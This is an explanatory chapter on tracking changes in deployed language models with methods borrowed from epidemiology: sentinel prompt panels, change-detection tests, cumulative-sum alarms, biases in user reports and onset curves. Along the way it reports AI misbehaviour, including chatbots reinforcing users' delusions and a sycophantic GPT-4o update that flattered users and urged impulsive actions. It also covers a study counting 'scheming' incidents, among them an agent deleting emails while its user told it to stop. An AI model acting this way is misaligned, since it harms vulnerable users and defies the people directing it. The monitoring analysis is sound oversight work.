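The 2023 study compared two snapshots with known dates, but outside researchers often have only a product name, and the company may change what that name refers to. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, when they tested how ChatGPT responds to users who seem manic, delusional or drawn to conspiracy theories. They took the opening user messages from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, and another language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns.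 They ran 14 scenarios with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, each through the chat interface and through the API, the interface that programmers use, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every response for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help.

GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.4 in the chat interface, where it also suggested outside help about 40 times as often. OpenAI's documentation indicates that both serve the same model. If so, a researcher who switched from the API to the chat interface between tests would record a 42% drop in harmful behaviour even though the model hadn't changed. GPT-5's scores differed less, and its score was higher in the chat interface.

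Kirgis and colleagues then compared their API results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's results from mid-August, using the same 14 scenarios and the same automatic grader. GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour in August, but showed more protective than harmful behaviour in October. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates.

The stable GPT-4o results are the best evidence that GPT-5 really changed, because a fault in the simulated user or the grader would probably have moved both models' scores. However, GPT-4o behaved so badly that a grader that had become stricter about mild cases might have changed only GPT-5's scores. There were also only 14 conversations per model on each date. Still, chance or a slightly different grader seems unlikely to reverse a ten-to-one ratio.

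The design provides much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI describes the endpoint, the address programs send requests to, as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. A new snapshot is therefore the obvious explanation, but a new system prompt or safety filter could have had the same effect. The October requests also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI companies, so an investigator would want to confirm that the August requests took the same route. With only two dates, nobody can tell whether the behaviour changed overnight or gradually over the seven weeks between them.

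### Setting up a sentinel panel

More frequent measurements would have narrowed that seven-week window. Public health agencies get frequent measurements from sentinel sites, a few chosen clinics that report the same information every week. The equivalent for a language model is a sentinel panel, a fixed set of prompts sent to the product on a schedule. Garcia-Lorite and Merino describe the core of the method, which is to repeat fixed prompts, keep the first results as a baseline and measure how far later results differ from it. A version for Alder, with some additions for outbreak work, might go as follows.

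1. Choose the prompts. Some should resemble those that have drawn "captain", and others should be ordinary requests from many subjects.
2. Fix everything else, including the wording, the randomness setting and the interface. Start each run in a new conversation with no stored memories.
3. Run each prompt many times over several ordinary days to establish the baseline and its normal variation.
4. Repeat the panel on a schedule, at different hours, and store every response in full with its time and whatever the product reveals about its version.
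5. Send the same prompts to a preserved snapshot. If its rate of "captain" rises too, the fault is in the test.
6. In each round, regrade some of the baseline responses. If their grades change, the grader has changed.
7. Compare the new results with the baseline.

For the last step, Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest measures such as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share. Suppose that Alder used "captain" in 1% of baseline responses, "friend" in 4% and neither in 95%, and that today's figures are 3%, 4% and 93%. The changes are 2, 0 and 2 percentage points, so the distance is 2 points. The researchers allow comparison with either the original baseline or the previous round. An outbreak investigator needs the original baseline, because a habit that grows by a tiny amount each day will never look unusual compared with the previous day's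 figure.

### Testing whether two sets of outputs match

A panel graded only for "captain" will show nothing about other changes. Statisticians have a more general approach, the two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted it to language models. They score the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word), and then calculate:

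distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If one model produced both sets of responses, responses should resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the distance between the sets should be close to zero. To estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce, investigators can pool all the responses, split them at random into two new sets, recalculate the distance, and repeat many times. If fewer than 5% of the distances from these random splits are as large as the real one, investigators conclude that the sets differ. With this threshold, about 5% of comparisons between identical models will produce a false alarm.

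Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% with 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, so it typically missed about 23% of real changes. These changes were watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test did much worse with the mildest form of quantisation. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. They found that 11 gave different outputs from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

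Later tests are cheaper. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some companies let customers see the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these log probabilities. They do this ten times for each of the two versions, average the results and apply a shuffling test. They compared three methods on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. The score in the table is the probability that a method gives a higher reading for an altered copy than for the original, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

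| Method | Prompts, with ten samples each | Score (95% interval) | Cost of sampling each prompt hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 25 | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | $146 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 | 0.88 (0.80–0.94) | $332 |
| Log probabilities | 1 | 0.92 (0.86–0.96) | $0.14 |

The intervals for the last two methods overlap, so log probabilities may not be more accurate than algebra questions, but they are cheaper. Cost matters for a panel that has to run for months. Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier project that tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

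They also monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had set a strict threshold, but no company confirmed any of the changes, so the number of false alarms is unknown. They had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid the need for log probabilities by finding prompts for which two different tokens are tied as the model's first choice. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, which shows up in ordinary output. They report accuracy similar to that of the best log-probability methods, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar comparison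 to agents, using how often an agent chooses each of its tools.

None of these tests identifies the cause. The log-probability test can detect a single step of extra training, but it can also detect a change of graphics chip, and either may be unrelated to the "captain" behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues recommend the test as a cheap first alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. For Alder, a change detected on 3 March would be a good reason to compare panel responses from before and after that date.

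### Adding up small excesses

A panel produces a new count every day, and someone has to decide when a rise is large enough to act on. Suppose Alder's company sends 2,000 panel prompts a day and normally gets "captain" in 1% of the responses, or 20 cases. (The rate is higher than in ordinary traffic because many of the prompts invite the habit.) An update then raises the rate to 1.5%, or 30 cases a day. Chance moves the count by four or five on a typical day, so a single day with 30 cases is weak evidence that the rate has changed.

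The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, deals with this by adding up the daily excesses. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to a 1954 paper by Page and gives the usual formula:

today's total = yesterday's total + today's cases − baseline − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

The allowance stops small random excesses from accumulating. A common choice is half the rise the company wants to catch, so 5 here. The company also needs a threshold for the alarm, say 22. After the update, the total grows by an average of 30 − 20 − 5 = 5 a day, reaching 20 after four days and 25 after five, which sets off the alarm. In this invented run of counts, the update arrives on day 4.

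| Day | Cases | Cases minus 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | −7 | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | +6 | 6 |
| 5 | 26 | +1 | 7 |
| 6 | 33 | +8 | 15 |
| 7 | 29 | +4 | 19 |
| 8 | 32 | +7 | 26 (alarm) |

Bigger changes set off the alarm sooner. If the rate jumped to 3%, the first day's 60 cases would be enough. The allowance would exactly cancel a rise to 1.25%, or 25 cases a day, so the alarm would go off only when chance pushed the counts high enough, which would take about a month on average.

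If only chance affects the counts, a threshold of 22 gives less than one false alarm a century, so the company could lower it. At a threshold of 10, the alarm would usually sound on about the third day, with a false alarm roughly every 16 months. A rule that triggers on any day with 35 or more cases would take about five days to catch the rise, but would give a false alarm only about every two years.

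Those figures are for one behaviour. A company that tracked 100 unrelated behaviours with a threshold of 10 would get a false alarm about every five days. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, found this problem in five common methods for detecting changes in data. Even when each check has a small error rate, false alarms accumulate until staff tire of them, and the standard correction for multiple tests often makes real changes harder to detect.

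Repeating an ordinary significance test as data arrive can produce many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies graders whose standards shift over time. Repeating a test with a nominal error rate of 5% after every new observation raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A method closely related to the cumulative sum cut these figures to 8% and 3%, but it detected a subtle shift towards leniency in only 8% and 40% of streams.

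The right threshold depends on how much harm a delay would do. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests alarms for models that predict patients' medical risks, warns against simply choosing the setting with no false alarms, since a faulty model may keep scoring patients until the alarm goes off. Alder can wait a week to learn about "captain", but if its panel tracked dangerous medical advice, the company should accept many more false alarms.

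### Behaviours outside the panel

The panel can detect only behaviour that its prompts elicit and its graders look for. Before the first complaint, nobody at Alder would have thought to count "captain". The panel can also miss rare behaviours. One that occurs once in 10,000 responses has only an 18% chance of appearing in a day's 2,000 prompts. Single prompts also miss behaviour that emerges late in a conversation. One of Kirgis and colleagues' research assistants described a GPT-4o conversation in which the model calmed the user down for the first five turns, then began to escalate rapidly at around the seventh.

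Storing the full responses helps with behaviours that nobody anticipated. When the first "captain" complaint arrives, the company can search months of old panel responses for the word to obtain a baseline, much as epidemiologists test stored blood samples for a newly discovered virus. This works only if some of the prompts elicit the habit, so the panel should include ordinary requests on many subjects. Even so, companies' internal tests have missed real faults, and the first sign of a new behaviour will often be a user's complaint, with the biases that complaints bring.

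## Why user reports can mislead

The number of complaints about a behaviour is a poor measure of how common the behaviour is, because that number depends on three things:

expected reports = rate per use × amount of use × chance that someone reports a case

Suppose a deployed model uses the word "captain" in 0.1% of its responses. In February it gives a million responses, so 1,000 contain the word. If users report 1% of these, the company gets 10 complaints. In March the model gives two million responses, and a popular joke about the habit makes users five times as likely to report it. Now 2,000 responses contain the word, users report 5% of them, and the company gets 100 complaints. Complaints have risen tenfold even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

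User reports can also hide a real change. If the behaviour became twice as common just as users got tired of joking about it and became half as likely to report it, the number of complaints would stay the same.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* lists the same three influences on public counts of AI incidents. Alder's company knows how much traffic it served, so it can at least adjust its complaint counts for usage. Outsiders usually can't, and nobody can tell from complaints alone how likely a problem is to be reported.

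### What changes the chance of a report

Reports arrive late, so the most recent weeks appear to have fewer cases than they did, and new totals include old events. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news coverage, gained 109 entries between February and April 2026. Atherton (2026) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that not all of them describe events from those months. Plotting cases by report date may show a rise that began after the behaviour had stopped.

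Publicity prompts people to report things they would otherwise have ignored. Medicine regulators regularly face this problem. Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets patients report suspected reactions to a medicine. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites the scheme as a precedent for collecting reports about AI, because the reports are useful together even though nobody can vouch for each one. But Yellow Card reports don't show how many people took the medicine without trouble, and a news story about a side effect can prompt reports from patients who had the symptom for months. Similarly, someone who saw "captain" in February and thought nothing of it may complain in March after hearing the joke.

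After a new version launches, people look for differences, and some will blame it for habits that the old version had too. A complaint made the day after a launch is therefore weak evidence that the new version introduced the habit, unless the habit is absent from the company's older logs. Such complaints can still be right, as those about Claude in August and September 2025 were.

A funny screenshot of one conversation can produce hundreds of posts. They are all evidence of a single case, so the line listing should have one row for that conversation.

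Other behaviours produce almost no reports. Few users complain that a chatbot flatters them, or tell the company about an occasional extra mention of goblins. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that developers may be unable to share transcripts for confidentiality reasons, and that less technical users may not realise they have seen anything unusual. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew mostly on public documents for its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and warns that companies may have missed or not disclosed much more severe incidents. Reports can also be skewed by the platform they come from. Much of the evidence on spiral personas, for example, comes from Reddit, and people who post there are not typical users.

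### Checking incident counts against mandatory reports

To measure how far these biases distort a count, researchers need a more complete record to compare it with. California has such a record for autonomous vehicles because it requires every company that tests them on public roads to report any collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these reports with the AI Incident Database, which held 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, described in 565 media reports.

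The researchers wanted to place each month in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", much as health agencies describe the stages of an epidemic. Their method corrects for delay, exposure and media attention.

The correction for delay is called nowcasting. Researchers measure how long past reports took to arrive, then scale up the recent counts:

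estimated incidents = incidents reported so far ÷ share normally reported by this point

If 40% of incidents are normally reported within a month, two reports about last month suggest that five incidents occurred. In the vehicle data, the average reporting delay was 170 days. A few very late reports account for much of that average, since the curve fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days.

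The correction for exposure divides incidents by miles driven. Mileage figures were available only for December 2020 to November 2024, when the database recorded 39 incidents and the cars drove 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile fell slightly, though the fall could be due to chance. The rate is approximate because the mileage covers only California, while the incidents include some from elsewhere.

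To account for media attention, the researchers used Google searches as a measure of public interest, but only in a second case study, on deepfakes. When searches for "deepfake" were one standard deviation higher, the expected number of incidents was 88% higher, after allowing for time and the availability of deepfake software. This result, too, could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Correcting for searches could also remove part of a real surge in deepfakes, because a surge would itself make people search for the word.

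The researchers did not correct the autonomous vehicle counts for media coverage, because they judged that bursts of coverage were short and did not systematically bias reporting. One of their own examples makes this doubtful. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collision reports to California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the average monthly count for all autonomous vehicles was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the researchers attribute to a spike in coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but the database count did not reflect the fall in Cruise's collision reports.

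Overall, the two records had little in common. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the database by two months to allow for slow reporting raised it only to 0.20. The two records put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

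kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so the database contained almost no information about the phase given in the mandatory reports.

This measures more than reporting bias, because the two records count different things. The database includes incidents outside California and incidents with Teslas, which have a human supervisor. It was also empty in 46 of the 85 months compared, while California had at least one collision every month, so the phases could not have matched in those 46 months. But anyone who uses a public database to track an AI behaviour will face similar differences, usually without a mandatory record that would reveal them.

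The researchers conclude that statistics from such a database can inform experts but can't replace them. To illustrate this, they read the vehicle reports themselves, setting aside the Teslas and concentrating on California. They identified three turning points: the first incident with a Waymo car in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. These matched two of the most important shifts in the mandatory record. The demonstration is useful but a weak test, since the researchers already had the mandatory record and knew the industry's history. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in the count mostly reflect miles driven. An outbreak investigator can't assume that, because they are looking for a recent change for the worse.

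The deepfake study gives another reason to involve experts. The six-phase rules label the period from March 2022 to September 2025 "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers call it "unmitigated" because nobody has shown that any intervention reduced the underlying risk. The counts can't show which label is right. The paper's summary describes the framework as a way of "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it".

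### The fivefold rise in "scheming" posts

In March 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published a widely noticed count of AI "scheming" incidents found by searching the social network X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

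Researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The table shows how they narrowed these down.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming | 895 |
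| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Merging posts about the same event was essential, because 112 of the 895 posts described one incident, in which an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user was telling it to stop. Some duplicates seem to have survived. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although they described two of the posts as being about the same deleted database, two as being about the same wiped codebase, and one as a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion also looks like one that Fortune reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few errors like these would barely affect the total, but they can add old events to a count of new ones.

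Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. To test whether people were simply posting more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with two other series. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. With both series held constant, the estimated daily growth in incidents fell from about 1.3% to 0.8%. Over the 120 days or so between the middle of the first month and the middle of the last, the lower rate gives a rise of about 2.6 times instead of nearly five. General posting therefore accounts for a good part of the increase, but not all of it.

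These controls make it unlikely that the whole rise came from people complaining more about AI in general. A change of grader doesn't explain the rise either, since the same model scored the posts from every month. But the controls can't distinguish more misbehaviour per use from more use, because they measure how much people talk about AI, not how many people run agents that can delete files or send emails. The agent framework OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and new coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed in the next few months. If the number of agents in use had tripled while each behaved as before, incidents would have tripled too, with little effect on complaints about AI in general.

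The controls also miss changes in what people post. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the minimum score of 5, which the scoring guide gives to clear but limited evidence. If users had simply started to include more of the transcript in their screenshots, some posts that would once have scored 4 and been excluded would have scored 5. A famous incident, such as the deleted emails, may also lead people to post about different incidents of their own, and merging duplicates would not remove those posts.

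Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the rise could reflect a greater tendency to scheme, but also wider deployment of agents, heavier use or changes in reporting, and that they lack the denominator needed to tell. The news coverage was less careful. Common Dreams reported that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often" as in October, which is a claim about the rate. The OECD's incident monitor logged the study itself as an AI incident, and the entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, lists at least 15 articles about the study.

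The later figures are just as hard to interpret. The think tank's Loss of Control Observatory continued the count and found 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented July as a record, but July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in February and March. The count had roughly halved between those peaks. Changes in the models' behaviour could explain the fall and rise, but so could changes in use, in users' interest in posting or in the search itself.

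### Getting a fairer count

Investigators who have to rely on public reports should at least keep the search constant, with the same platforms, search terms, grader and number of hours from the first week to the last. Otherwise the count may rise because the investigators have become more interested. The count can also rise when a new product appears, even if the search terms stay the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' list of search terms includes "openclaw", which nobody could have posted about before the product existed. Reporting the trend separately for products that were available throughout would help.

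A control series of unrelated complaints can show whether there are more users or users have become more talkative, but it removes only the influences that also affect the complaints being investigated. Alder's company could use complaints about billing. In the example at the start of this section, these would have doubled between February and March along with use, while complaints about "captain" rose tenfold. Dividing the tenfold rise by the twofold rise leaves a fivefold rise, which is still entirely due to the joke because it made people report "captain" but not billing errors.

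The OECD makes a similar comparison for news, noting that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share is a reason not to read too much into the raw count, but it doesn't show that AI has become safer, because a boom in stories about AI companies' stock prices would also lower it.

Nowcasting helps with the most recent weeks if reporting delays stay about the same, but they often change. Before 2019, reports of deepfakes in the AI Incident Database could lag several years behind the events, but from 2021 the median delay was one day. If publicity makes Alder's users complain on the same day instead of a week later, a correction based on the old delays will show a false surge.

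The most reliable way for a company to avoid the bias in user reports is to draw a random sample of its traffic each week and check it against the case definition. A case then has the same chance of being sampled whether or not anybody noticed it. The sample has to be large if the behaviour is rare. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 responses would contain about ten cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. A sample of 100,000 would narrow that to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

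Random samples also show how the chance of a report has changed. If the samples put Alder's rate at 0.1% in both months, the company can estimate 1,000 cases in February and 2,000 in March. It received 10 complaints in February and 100 in March, so users would have reported 1% of cases in the first month and 5% in the second. The company would have no outbreak to investigate, because the rate of the behaviour stayed the same. Outsiders can't sample a company's traffic, so they would have to use a sentinel panel or persuade the company to publish its rates.

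### What companies have to report

Legal reporting requirements could supply some of the missing figures, but most apply only after something serious has happened. The EU's AI Act, whose obligations take effect in stages, requires serious incidents to be reported within 2 to 15 days, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues note. The Act defines these incidents by their consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. These also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

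Neither law would require Alder's company to report that its assistant had started calling people "captain". A general drift towards flattery wouldn't qualify either, although a death linked to a flattering answer might. The regulator would then hear about the death but not necessarily about the months of change before it. Most incidents in the scheming study would probably also fall below these thresholds, since the harm was usually minor or easy to reverse.

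California's rule for driverless cars is much better suited to detecting a shift that looks harmless. Companies must report minor collisions as well as serious ones, so if a software update made cars brake slightly late, a run of minor collisions could reveal the problem before anyone was hurt. The mileage reports would then show whether the cars were crashing more often per mile or just driving further.

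*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends widening the EU duty to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity, and legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. Even this might not cover "captain", because the paper's proposed trigger is "any unwanted harm to legal rights". To catch a change that harms nobody, a law would have to require companies to disclose changes in behaviour regardless of harm, along with how much traffic they measured them in.

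## Reading the timing of onset

Once investigators have cases they trust, they can plot when each one began. Epidemiologists call the resulting bar chart an epidemic curve, and the equivalent for a language model is an onset curve. The shape of either curve gives clues to how a problem spreads and sometimes to when it started.

The most important date is the date of onset, which can be weeks before anyone reports or confirms the case. CDC lists 22 people who caught anthrax in the United States in 2001, when somebody sent the bacterium through the post. Nine fell ill between 22 September and 1 October, twelve between 14 and 25 October, and one in November. The twelve-day gap between the first two groups fits the postmarks on the letters, 18 September and 9 October. On a chart by date of diagnosis, these two groups overlap. The first person to fall ill was diagnosed on 19 October, the same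 day as a man who had been ill for five days.

A company with logs can easily date a case by the response's timestamp. If it counts affected users instead of responses, onset is each user's first affected response. Outsiders have to be more careful, because a screenshot posted on 10 March may show an answer from 3 March. A conversation can also start hours before the affected response. *Asking Grok* (2026) examines 169,137 exchanges with Grok, a chatbot that answers public questions on the social network X. In half of them, users called on Grok more than five hours after the thread began.

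The width of the bars also affects the pattern a chart shows. CDC plots the salmonella outbreak from the Maryland church fundraiser at several widths. Six-hour bars show three peaks and one-day bars show one, so a reader of the six-hour chart might look for three contaminated meals. CDC suggests trying several widths when the disease is unknown. For a chatbot, weekly counts could hide a fault that lasted an afternoon, while hourly counts will mostly reflect when people are awake. Investigators should therefore plot the rate beside the hourly counts.

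### The shape each pattern should produce

In a disease outbreak, much of the curve's shape comes from the incubation period. Guests who eat the same crab cakes fall ill at different times, so one meal produces a hump with a long right-hand tail. An edited system prompt affects responses as soon as it goes live, so the curve should be box-shaped, with a rate that jumps, stays level, and drops when the company removes the edit. The right-hand column below is a proposal based on this reasoning.

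| Pattern | Cases of disease | Rate of a behaviour in deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| Point source | Steep rise and slower fall within one incubation period | A short box |
| Continuing common source | Rise to a plateau that lasts until someone removes the source | A long box |
| Propagated spread | In theory, taller and taller peaks one incubation period apart | A step up with each new snapshot trained on affected outputs |
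| Shared ancestry | No common peak, as with an inherited disorder | A separate step in each model, on its own release date |
| Independent convergence | Scattered cases with no common date | A separate step in each model, on the date of its own change |

Timing can't distinguish shared ancestry from independent convergence if the effects of both appear when companies release new models. It also can't distinguish a point source from a continuing one while the fault is still active, because their box-shaped curves differ only in length. CDC also describes the jagged curve of an intermittent source, which a faulty server that goes in and out of service might produce. Real curves are untidy, and CDC warns that few propagated epidemics show the classic peaks.

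### Counting back to the exposure

CDC demonstrates counting back with a 2001 outbreak of hepatitis A linked to a Massachusetts sandwich shop. The first patient fell ill in the week of 28 October, and cases peaked in the week of 4 November. Counting back the average incubation period, about a month, from the peak puts exposure in early October. Counting back the minimum, about two weeks, from the first case puts it in the week of 14 October. An infected restaurant employee worked during that period. CDC also suggests counting the maximum incubation period back from the last case. If the three dates are far apart, the incubation period may vary widely or the outbreak may not have a point source.

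The epidemiologist Philip Sartwell gave this kind of reasoning a mathematical model in 1950. He found that incubation times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Two numbers, the median and a "dispersion factor", describe the distribution. About two-thirds of cases begin between the median divided by this factor and the median multiplied by it. Coulter's summary of Sartwell's paper, *The Distribution of Incubation Periods of Infectious Disease*, gives medians from 2.3 hours for bacterial food poisoning to 105 days for serum hepatitis. The factor lay between 1.14 and 1.58 in all but one of the series. With a median of ten days and a factor of 1.5, about two-thirds of patients would fall ill between about day 7 and day 15.

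In a point-source outbreak, everyone's incubation period starts at the same time, so the onset curve has the same shape as the distribution of incubation times. Nishiura (2007), in *Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases*, describes how Japanese epidemiologists used this to estimate an unknown date of exposure. Takeshi Hirayama's method, as Nishiura explains it, measures the distances from the median case to an early and a late point on the curve. Let *a* be the number of days from the 10% point to the median, and *b* the number from the median to the 90% point. For a log-normal distribution:

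days from exposure to the median case = (*a* × *b*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

The formula's estimate can be badly wrong. Meynell and Williams (1967), in *Estimating the date of infection from individual response times*, tried it on mice injected with tuberculosis. With *a* at 2.8 days and *b* at 3.6, it put the injection 12.6 days before the median death, on the 12th of the month, but the true date was the 5th. The formula divides by the small difference between *a* and *b*, so reducing *b* by 0.2 days would move the estimate by more than three days. When they replaced logarithms with reciprocals, which describe such data about equally well, the estimate moved to the end of the previous month. They concluded that neither method was of practical value.

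Researchers still use and adapt these models. *Counting the dead to determine the source and transmission* uses Sartwell's model to study how a herpesvirus reached oysters, and *Weibull-Type Incubation Period and Time of Exposure Using γ-Divergence* estimates the exposure date with a different distribution. The Weibull method still assumes that everyone was exposed at the same moment, which would not be true of a staged software release.

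### What takes the place of incubation

Without a Sartwell-style table for language models, investigators have to work out the delay separately for each layer.

A changed system prompt or a serving fault can affect the next response. Grok's median reply time in *Asking Grok* was 2.68 minutes, so a bad instruction could produce a public case within minutes. Rare behaviours take longer to appear, especially when traffic is low. At one case per 10,000 responses, a product that gives a million responses a day would produce a case about every 14 minutes, while one that gives 1,000 a day would take about ten days on average to produce its first. An investigator who treated that first case as the start would date the change about ten days too late.

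When a snapshot is updated, the delay before onset comes mostly from the rollout schedule. Some users get the update days before others, and each user's exposure starts when they get it.

Training data can take months to affect a deployed model, because they have no effect until a new snapshot ships. Suppose a forum fills with pirate talk in January, a company collects it in March, and the model trained on it comes out in September. The onset curve would step up in September. Investigators could use the curve to trace the change to the release, but everything else that went into the new snapshot would have the same onset date, and the curve would not show that the cause dated from January.

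Investigators inside a company can compare the curve with a dated list of changes at every layer. Outsiders often have no such list. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that companies make many of these changes silently. Hourly monitoring like that of Chauvin and colleagues can supply approximate dates, but they flagged only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, so they could miss a subtle change.

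### A staged rollout that looks like contagion

Companies often release an update to a small share of traffic first. Suppose a product gives a million responses a day, and a faulty update produces the unwanted behaviour in 2% of its responses, while the old version never produces it. The company raises the update's share of traffic on days 1, 3, 5 and 7.

| Day | Share of traffic | Exposed responses | Cases | Rate among exposed responses | Rate among all responses |
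|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 5% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 25% | 250,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 2% |

The count levels off at 20,000, because the update has no more traffic to reach. Someone who saw only the counts up to day 5 might think that each case was causing five more every two days, and would forecast 25,000 cases for day 7 and 125,000 for day 9.

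The right denominator is the number of responses that came from the update. The rate among those responses stays at 2% as the rollout grows from 1% of traffic to full release, while the rate across all traffic rises a hundredfold along with the case count. A company that logs the snapshot behind each response could calculate the 2% rate on day 1. With 200 cases in 10,000 responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%, so the company could predict 17,000 to 23,000 cases a day at full release and stop the rollout at 1%.

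Outsiders who don't know the rollout shares can still look for steps in the count. It would stay near 200 on day 2 and near 1,000 on day 4, whereas with contagion it would normally keep growing between those dates. In practice the steps may be blurred, and a flat rate among exposed responses depends on the early users being similar to the later ones. If programmers got the update first and the fault mainly affected cooking advice, that rate would rise as the update reached cooks.

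If that rate rises among similar users, the rollout can't fully explain the increase. One model training another can't explain it either as long as the snapshot stays the same. A memory feature might be feeding old answers into new conversations, or users might be trying to provoke the behaviour after reading about it.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, it was clear from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, then started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due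 to get it later on Tuesday, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported.

Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so the company released it.

The timing made the update the likely cause, but couldn't show which part of it was responsible. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May lists several changes, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they might have caused the problem. Because the changes reached users at the same time, an onset curve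 couldn't separate their effects.

The end of the episode is harder to interpret because the prompt edit and the rollback started within about a day of each other. OpenAI's accounts don't include daily rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each change helped. Hourly rates for free and paying users might have shown this, because the two groups got the old version back at different times.

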